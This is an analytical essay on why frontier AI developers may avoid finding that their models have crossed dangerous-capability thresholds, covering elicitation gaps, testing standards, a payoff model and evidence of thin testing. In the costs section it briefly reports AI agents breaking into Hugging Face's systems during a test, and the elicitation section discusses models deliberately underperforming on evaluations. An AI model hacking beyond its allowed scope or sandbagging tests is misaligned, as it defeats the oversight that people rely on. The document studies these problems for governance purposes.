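# Developer Incentives to Avoid Tripping AI Capability Triggers

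## Capability triggers and what it costs to trip one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have promised to apply stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of such an ability. That level is a capability trigger, which the companies call a capability threshold. The triggered obligation is what the developer must do when a model reaches it, such as add safeguards, tighten security, or hold back training or release. The developer sets out its triggers, tests and obligations in a published safety framework. Because the obligations are expensive and the developer usually runs the tests itself, it has a reason not to find that its model has reached a trigger.

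In 2023 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers set capability thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if the protections are not in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework that September, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach. Sixteen companies signed up to the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

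### One commitment, from test to consequence

These frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023, describes them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky works through the case of a novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon.

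Such a person can already read textbooks but lacks an expert adviser who can look at a failed step and explain what went wrong. The fear is that a model could be that adviser for anyone who asks. The "if" of the commitment is therefore a model whose interactive advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Under the "then," the developer may release the model only in ways that prevent a determined user from extracting that advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep such a model.

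OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar commitment. A model reaches the "High" trigger for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have matching security controls, and it must put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. A model reaches the next trigger, "Critical", if it could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

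Testers can't directly check whether a model has reached the novice trigger, because that would mean giving novices a laboratory and the model and telling them to make a weapon. They use substitutes instead. They can have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, with and without the model. They can also let novices message a human expert, keep the transcripts, and later check whether the model gives the same answers as the expert. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real job, so a model that cannot answer them could hardly coach someone through the work. A model that answers them well may or may not have reached the trigger, so the developer needs a harder test or has to decide without one.

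Suppose the developer concludes that the model has reached the trigger. For nearly the same novice threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes protections such as classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, attack exercises, public rewards for anyone who finds a way around the block, and security controls.

### Elicitation, ruling in and ruling out

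A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt, sets a demanding standard. It says testers should make the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the weights and code might make, which could include training the model further on harmful tasks, having several copies work together, and connecting any tools that raise the odds of success. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what better elicitation would have shown. Because of this gap, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

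Since tests leave doubt, a framework also needs a default for doubtful cases. Under a rule-in standard, the obligation applies only if the tests show that the capability is present. Amazon's framework reads as rule-in, since its teams apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the obligation applies unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. METR's template uses a rule-out standard, requiring safeguards whenever the developer lacks reasonably strong evidence of absence.

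On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical here means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began tightening its controls and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

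Each standard gives developers a different way to avoid a trigger. Under rule-in, a developer can avoid obligations by testing little. Under rule-out, it has to test, but it can get the low score it needs by eliciting the model's capabilities poorly. A rule-out standard therefore depends on whether whoever judges the evidence is willing to discount low scores from half-hearted tests. That judgment gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

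### Who decides

In the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, and in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the developer sets the trigger, runs the test, judges the result and changes the rule when the trigger looks wrong. At Anthropic, a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of the policy, and the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, before changing it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders.

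| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the trigger | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the scaling officer | Advisory group approves the threat models behind it | The company |
| Runs the test | Company experts, some outside parties | Company staff | Company staff, outside experts "as needed" |
| Judges the result | Chief executive and scaling officer | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | An internal "governance function" |
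| Changes the rule | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Corporate governance bodies |

Outsiders have a limited role in this arrangement. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must obtain outside review when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, and the trust can ask for a review at other times. The yearly third-party check that Anthropic commissions covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the April 2026 update an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind also controls who its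 testers are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. It keeps triggers for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Since a rewrite in February, it has separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter standards that the company recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to meet alone. OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its main framework, from April 2025, when it assessed Astra in September. It had said in August that it would revise that framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported in late September that the company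 was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers OpenAI's legal duties. Google DeepMind has used version 3.1 of its framework since 17 April, with "critical capability levels" and a new, lower tier of "tracked" ones. California, New York and the European Union now regulate frameworks of this kind for the largest developers, though California, for one, leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer.

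### The costs

The fullest record of what tripping a trigger costs comes from Astra, but some of those costs resulted from an incident OpenAI was also dealing with. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

The most direct cost is building and running safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That expense continues for as long as the work does. OpenAI also rebuilt its training and testing environments with stronger isolation and less internet access, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research as a result.

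Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security. At launch, it planned to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers blocked this way can take their work to a competitor.

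Tighter security burdens the developer's own researchers, who have to work with fewer privileges and connections. Google DeepMind openly weighs this burden when it recommends security levels. It recommends a moderate level for its cyber trigger because it thinks the "costs to innovation" of anything higher are probably not warranted. It recommends a much stricter level for a model that could fully automate the work of its research teams, despite the harm to innovation, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

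Tripping a trigger can also delay a release. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, but the trigger added its own requirements, including monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Astra came out on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning, so the trigger can't have delayed the launch by more than that. A developer with no adequate safeguards within reach would fare much worse, because at Critical the written policy requires a halt with no end date.

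Delay hurts a developer more when its competitors keep going. Anthropic says it no longer commits to the strictest standards on its own because, if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind likewise holds that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. These public safety arguments may well be right, but the companies making them would also lose commercially in the situations they describe, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each concern influenced the companies' positions.

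The effect of publicity is the least certain. A developer that says its model has tripped a trigger is also announcing that it has built something dangerous, and it may have to explain itself to officials. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Axios put the restrictions on Astra in its headline. But news that a model can break into hardened systems also advertises the model to some customers.

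Most of these burdens apply only when somebody at the company concludes that the model has reached the trigger. A developer can stay below the trigger by making the model actually safer, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge from it, and no one should object to that. There are four other ways. The developer can test less, or put less effort into elicitation, so that the capability does not show. It can choose tests that the model is likely to fail and give itself the benefit of the doubt on close results. It can rewrite the threshold or the safeguards attached to it. Or it can time and scope its releases so that the model falls outside the rule when the rule would apply. Each of these four has an innocent version that looks much the same from outside, since a developer may drop a test because the test was bad or move a threshold because the threshold was wrong.

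## When avoiding a trigger pays: a model of the developer's choice

A developer gains from any of these moves only if meeting the obligation would cost it more than going without the safeguards. A small payoff model illustrates this comparison. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are made up because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI model is past the trigger | 0.3 |
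| d | Chance that a test shows this, if it is so | 0.8 |
| k | Cost of testing | 5 |
| C | Cost of the triggered obligation | 400 or 50 |
| L | The developer's own expected loss if a model past the trigger has no safeguards | 100 |
| qF | Chance of being found out (q) times the penalty (F) | 100 |

A developer that skips the test pays nothing up front. If its AI model is past the trigger, it bears the loss and risks the penalty, so skipping costs p·(L + qF) = 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average.

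A developer that tests pays k whatever happens. With probability p·d the test reveals the crossing and the developer pays C to comply, which spares it both the loss and the penalty. With probability p·(1 − d) the test misses the crossing, and the developer is as exposed as if it had never looked. Comparing the two totals, testing is cheaper only when

p·d·(qF + L − C) > k

The left side is the average gain from finding a crossing in time to act on it. When C is 400, it is 0.24 × (200 − 400), or −48, so the developer does not test. When C is 50, it is 0.24 × 150, or +36, which exceeds the test's cost of 5. The developer tests only when C is below about 179.

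Suppose the developer has tested anyway, with C at 400, and the result is positive. Complying costs 400 and hiding the result costs 200, so the developer would rather hide it. If C were below 200, it would rather comply. When C is between 179 and 200, the developer would therefore comply after a positive result but does not find testing worthwhile.

Testing also costs an honest developer more. At 400, a company willing to hide a positive result loses only the 5 it spent on the test. A company that would always comply loses 53, because it would have to pay for compliance if the result were positive. A company that won't hide results can therefore have more reason not to test.

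When compliance is expensive, the developer has more reason to avoid testing as the AI model becomes more likely to be dangerous. Doubling the chance p to 0.6 turns −48 into −96. When compliance costs 50 and p is below about 4%, the developer also skips the test, but only because it is unlikely to find anything.

The payoff model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. If one safe model in ten failed the test, testing would cost a compliant developer another 28 on average when C is 400. The payoff model also applies the same penalty to a developer that never tested and to one that hid a result. Where penalties depend on what the developer knew, not testing becomes even more attractive.

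### The terms in practice

The chance d depends mostly on elicitation, and spending more on tests does not guarantee a clear answer. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision of the company's framework in February 2026, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

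Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 gives an idea of what goes into L. The company warned investors that its AI models could develop faster than its safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warned that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. An industry-wide loss like this hits a developer even if its own safeguards are perfect, so it adds little to L, which counts only losses the developer can avoid by complying.

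L also has a ceiling, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Once the damage would bankrupt the developer, a worse disaster does not make L larger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

L also leaves out harm to outsiders, because the developer does not pay for it directly. The victims of an attack bear most of the damage, and it costs the company money only through lawsuits, regulators and departing customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as potential costs to Anthropic. This is unsurprising in a prospectus, which exists to warn shareholders,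 but a company weighing a test in purely financial terms would also leave out harm to others.

Suppose an unsafeguarded model past the trigger would do outsiders 1,000 of expected harm. If we count that harm and drop the penalty, because a fine only transfers money, the value to society of testing at C = 400 is 0.24 × (100 + 1,000 − 400), or +168, compared with −48 for the developer alone. The true gap is probably wider, since part of C is business that moves to a rival, which is a much smaller loss to society than to the developer.

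People at a company may also care about strangers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. In the example, a developer that gave harm to outsiders a quarter of the weight it gives its own losses would test even at 400. It is hard to tell from outside how much such concern affects decisions, and its influence may weaken as the sums grow.

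The chance of getting caught, q, depends on who can see the tests, including staff, outside testers and regulators. The penalty, F, includes embarrassment as well as fines. Karnofsky thinks that the prospect of public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews gives staff a strong incentive to meet a published goal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to the company's reputation, since doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators.

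### How competition raises the cost

The amount of lost business in C depends on what rivals do. A developer might pay 50 for safeguards and lose another 350 because customers leave during the delay, making C 400. If every rival had to pause to add the same safeguards, most of the 350 would disappear and C would be close to 50. The two cases in the payoff model could therefore describe the same company, with the same AI model and safeguards, facing different competitors.

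The real sums are probably larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $400 million is a little over two days of sales. A delayed release does not stop sales of existing models, but it can slow growth. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, and losing a tenth of that growth would reduce sales by about $500 million in one quarter, though profit by much less. Mowshowitz considers even 45% disappointing and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors'. If he is right, customers switch quickly when a developer falls behind.

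Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as "an opportunity rather than a warning", and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He does not think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back. If he is right, a developer can't count on its rivals to lower C voluntarily. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but say Anthropic should therefore be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

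A positive finding may also create legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and an announcement that a model has become dangerous is such a statement.

### Weak tests

A strict rule-out standard changes the calculation because a developer that skips the test must then comply, at a cost of C = 400. Testing costs 113 on average, so the developer tests. A poor test is even cheaper if whoever judges the evidence accepts the result. Lowering d from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the average cost from 113 to 77, and a test that never detects anything cuts it to 65. At C = 50, the good test is cheaper, with an average cost of 29 compared with 56 for the poor one.

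Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories and asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They argue that companies may prefer insufficiently rigorous safety evaluations, because their models are less likely to fail them. Companies may also want to design the tests themselves so that they can tilt them in their own favour. This could be harmless if the tests suit how the company already works, or harmful if they look demanding but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests is only a partial solution, since a company can favour those who write easy ones. Delaney et al. point out that some financial auditors have been too lenient for this reason.

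Developers also have incentives to test well. According to the same analysis, a company gains from tests credible enough to support a claim that its systems are safe. Good elicitation also makes the model better at the task, and what the testers learn can go into the next product. In the payoff model, these benefits would offset part of k but do little to offset a large C.

This argument about motives does not show that any company weakened a test. Delaney and colleagues also left the companies' values out of the analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect decisions.

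### Testimony from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's post is the most direct evidence that people inside a company feel this pull. He published it on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the third version of its framework. The two demanding triggers still ahead under the previous version were a higher level of ability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. People at the company generally took the policy to mean that, at either trigger, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting Anthropic's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach these levels within two years.

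In the payoff model, p was substantial and C was enormous. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a crossing could have been extremely damaging to the company and that he saw little public benefit in it. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". Williams and Freund list the incentive to avoid declaring a crossing among the company's justifications for the rewrite, which dropped the implied promise to pause.

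Karnofsky has a large personal interest in Anthropic. He joined in January 2025 to work on the framework (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). His wife is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. Her stake was worth $14.2 billion in the autumn of 2026 at the price investors had paid that spring (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). That includes about 264,500 options and stock units that Karnofsky holds. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Karnofsky has disclosed in a biography for the Carnegie Endowment that he also has a financial exposure to OpenAI through his wife. He was also defending his own work, since he had pushed for the revision for about a year.

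Both of Karnofsky's statements help Anthropic to some extent. If the old rules distorted the company's judgment, that is a reason to replace them, and if its past calls were reasonable, nobody needs to reopen them. But the first statement also hurts Anthropic, because it gives critics a reason to doubt every earlier finding that a model was below a trigger. Karnofsky could have defended the rewrite on competition alone, so his admission about distorted judgment is more believable than his reassurance about past calls.

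He felt the pressure himself and worked closely with the people who made the decisions, so he is well placed to know about it. It is harder for him to judge whether it changed any of those decisions, since people who lean towards a convenient answer usually think they are being fair. He writes that the views are his own and doesn't go through individual decisions. To check his reassurance, someone without a stake would have to judge the same evidence independently. He concedes that outside reviewers would be credible partly because they lack "the problematic incentives we have".

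Karnofsky's account covers one company, so it can't show how strong the pressure is elsewhere. Anthropic may feel it more than others because its staff take the framework seriously. He suspects that a company which adopted such a promise only to look good would simply abandon it when it began to hurt. Such a company would have little reason to skew its tests.

### Deliberate evasion and motivated judgment

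A high C can lead to a finding of "below the trigger" through either deliberate evasion or motivated judgment. In deliberate evasion, someone believes that the model is past the trigger, or expects a proper test to show it, and arranges for the record not to show this. In motivated judgment, someone weighs unclear evidence sincerely but leans towards "below the trigger". For example, a tester might recheck an alarming result but not a reassuring one, or attribute a high score to leaked questions when they would have accepted a low score without examining it. Karnofsky describes pressure that could produce motivated judgment, but nothing in his account amounts to deliberate evasion.

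Motivated judgment depends on ambiguous evidence, which is plentiful. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects it to last a long time. A developer in that position can defend either conclusion. An escape clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards when competitors lack similar ones, does not solve this problem. Williams and Freund warn that invoking one would give the company a reason to argue that its model adds little to the existing risk, even when it adds a lot.

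Some behaviour falls between the two. Karnofsky argues that people who apply a rule they think is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit. They run the required test without asking whether it would catch anything. Nobody has lied, and they may think they are sparing colleagues a pointless delay.

The difference between deliberate evasion and motivated judgment matters for remedies. A larger penalty deters a person who is calculating the odds of getting caught, but it has much less effect on someone who believes they have done nothing wrong. If declaring a crossing late also brings a penalty, a larger one may make it even harder for that person to accept that a crossing occurred. Deliberate evasion also tends to leave records, such as a message about a result that was left out of the report, while motivated judgment leaves a reasonable-sounding memo, which proves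 very little on its own.

A bias in close calls would show up more clearly over many decisions. If ten calls were each evenly balanced, all ten would go the developer's way by chance only about once in a thousand times. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind every call, including the ones the developer thought too easy to mention, to know which had been close.

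## Testing less, or with less effort

In the payoff model, a developer facing expensive obligations did best with a test that detects nothing, as long as whoever judged the evidence accepted the result. A developer can get close to such a test without deliberately designing one, by skimping on a sensible test, which is possible at every step.

### Where the savings are

Testers first choose which version of the model to test. The version customers get has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it can score zero on questions it could answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored roughly 0% on questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. After further training that removed the refusals and added practice in biology, it beat the human experts' score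 of about 20%.

Testers then give the model tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. Without them, a model may give up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, problems a real user would soon fix. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable to METR's.

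The number of attempts matters because attackers can usually try again. A model that solves a task one time in ten scores 10% on a single attempt, but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it for the same model with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of task in the test, costs more, and developers can easily leave it out. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a small open model solved 2.0% of a set of hacking puzzles on the first try before fine-tuning on similar puzzles, and 7.7% after.

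Testers also cap how long the model may work, usually in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that matter for a trigger.

Finally, tuning takes staff time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, in its study of the length of tasks AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolding for two of the models and less on the others. METR treats its results as lower bounds for this reason.

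### Why a low score settles so little

Because of the elicitation gap, a low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score is informative however lazy the test was. (Scores can also mislead upwards, when the answers have leaked or the grading is too generous, so a high score on a bad test is not proof of danger.)

How much effort the tests need depends on who might misuse the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers as stand-ins for the attacker and examines whether they have at least as much labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might use a model, but they do not outmatch everyone who will work on improving it after its release, so the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve.

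*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that safety frameworks implicitly assume adequate elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could justify this assumption for misuse by giving testers advantages that users lack, such as a model without refusals and the ability to fine-tune it. They see no way yet to justify it for a model acting on its own, because testers would need to reach the limit of the model's ability, and the model might be underperforming deliberately. Researchers studied a version of this problem in 2024 by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability, which is encouraging but only helps testers who do the fine-tuning.

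### How big the gap is

The best measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and mostly concern the token cap. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, raised the cap to 50 million tokens on a set of private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. It adds that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

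A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the gap in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In one test, a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

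McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests, with far larger budgets than usual and almost unlimited chances to resubmit an answer. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions, and in one of them it learned whether each answer was right.

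| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
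| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they should not be added. The two large budget gains also have margins of error almost as large as the gains. The study counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, which overstates the ability of a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Even so, a tester who allowed only one answer would have understated every model's ability on every test. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a budget cap that was harmless two years ago may not be now.

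A larger token budget does not always raise a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved its score. The model may have been close to its limit, although a doubling is small next to AISI's twentyfold increase. A flat score can also result from missing data. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Pro's score hardly moved with budget because the original run had a low spending cap and so contained almost no high-budget data. Other tests are too easy for a bigger budget to reveal anything. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks even at 2.5 million tokens, so measuring them properly requires harder tasks.

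Large token budgets are cheap by a leading developer's standards. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost around $5,000. Good scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert time cost far more and take weeks, which may not fit a release schedule.

### The record of thin testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and that the cuts affected both staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one person still testing OpenAI's models called the change "reckless". When Obsolete, a publication covering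 the company, asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework.

That framework does promise serious elicitation, including fine-tuning and the best available tools, with resources scaled to those of the attackers it considers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this promise at 75% and called for details on the resources OpenAI assumes attackers have and the computing power it uses for fine-tuning. But a written promise doesn't refute a report about how much time testers were given.

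Public records of outside testers' access give a partial check. miclchen compiled them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had about three weeks for o3 and o4-mini that spring, and three weeks for GPT-5 that summer. Testing periods did not simply keep shrinking after the Financial Times story. Still, nearly all of these are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests. The records also leave out companies' own testing, which may start much earlier.

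Anthropic's shortest recorded testing window came before the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6, when AISI had three working days with the model. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, has a section on Anthropic's "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had used the model itself to debug the systems for testing it. Mowshowitz notes that in one test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically, Opus 4.6 was "under-elicited" badly enough to undermine confidence in the result. Anthropic judged the model to be below its automated-research threshold but admitted that the judgment was getting harder. Mowshowitz's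 complaint is more about the evidence than the conclusion, since he would probably have been comfortable with the release after proper testing.

AI Lab Watch complained more broadly in 2025 that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their conclusions. The companies published scores, many of them high, but seldom explained why those scores meant that a model was safe. Their elicitation often looked poor where it was visible. In the most striking example, other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch calls its examples cherry-picked, because the public information does not allow a systematic count. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) systematically checked the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting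 standard. All three fell short on listing the elicitation conditions, so readers could not judge how hard the testers had tried.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The strongest counterexample is the study in which further training turned gpt-oss from a model that refused into one that outperformed the experts. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights in August 2025, after which it could no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget who lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They played that role using OpenAI's best training methods.

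For biology, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, trained it to search the web, and gathered specialist data. In early experiments it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, an earlier OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles and tried other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points.

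The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer, but it still fell short of experts on protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High trigger. The hacking scores hardly moved, and without hints every model scored zero on the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues listed reasons they might have underestimated the model's abilities, such as small training sets, simple tools and no attempt to restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

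METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the seven on elicitation, and at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as urgent. One check showed that scrutiny can also lower scores. An earlier version of the protocol test had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI had to correct it and rerun them all. The review was limited because OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days, required METR to get its approval before publishing its account, and never told METR what score would have counted as High.

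OpenAI had a strong incentive to avoid a High finding here, because most of its safeguards do not work on a model that anyone can download and retrain. It still tested the model thoroughly, perhaps partly because outsiders can retest a published model and would probably have exposed a weak test. But most models stay on their developers' servers, where outsiders cannot fine-tune them without permission.

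### Time, skill or will

A test can be poor because the testers lacked time, skill or motivation, and the score looks the same in each case.

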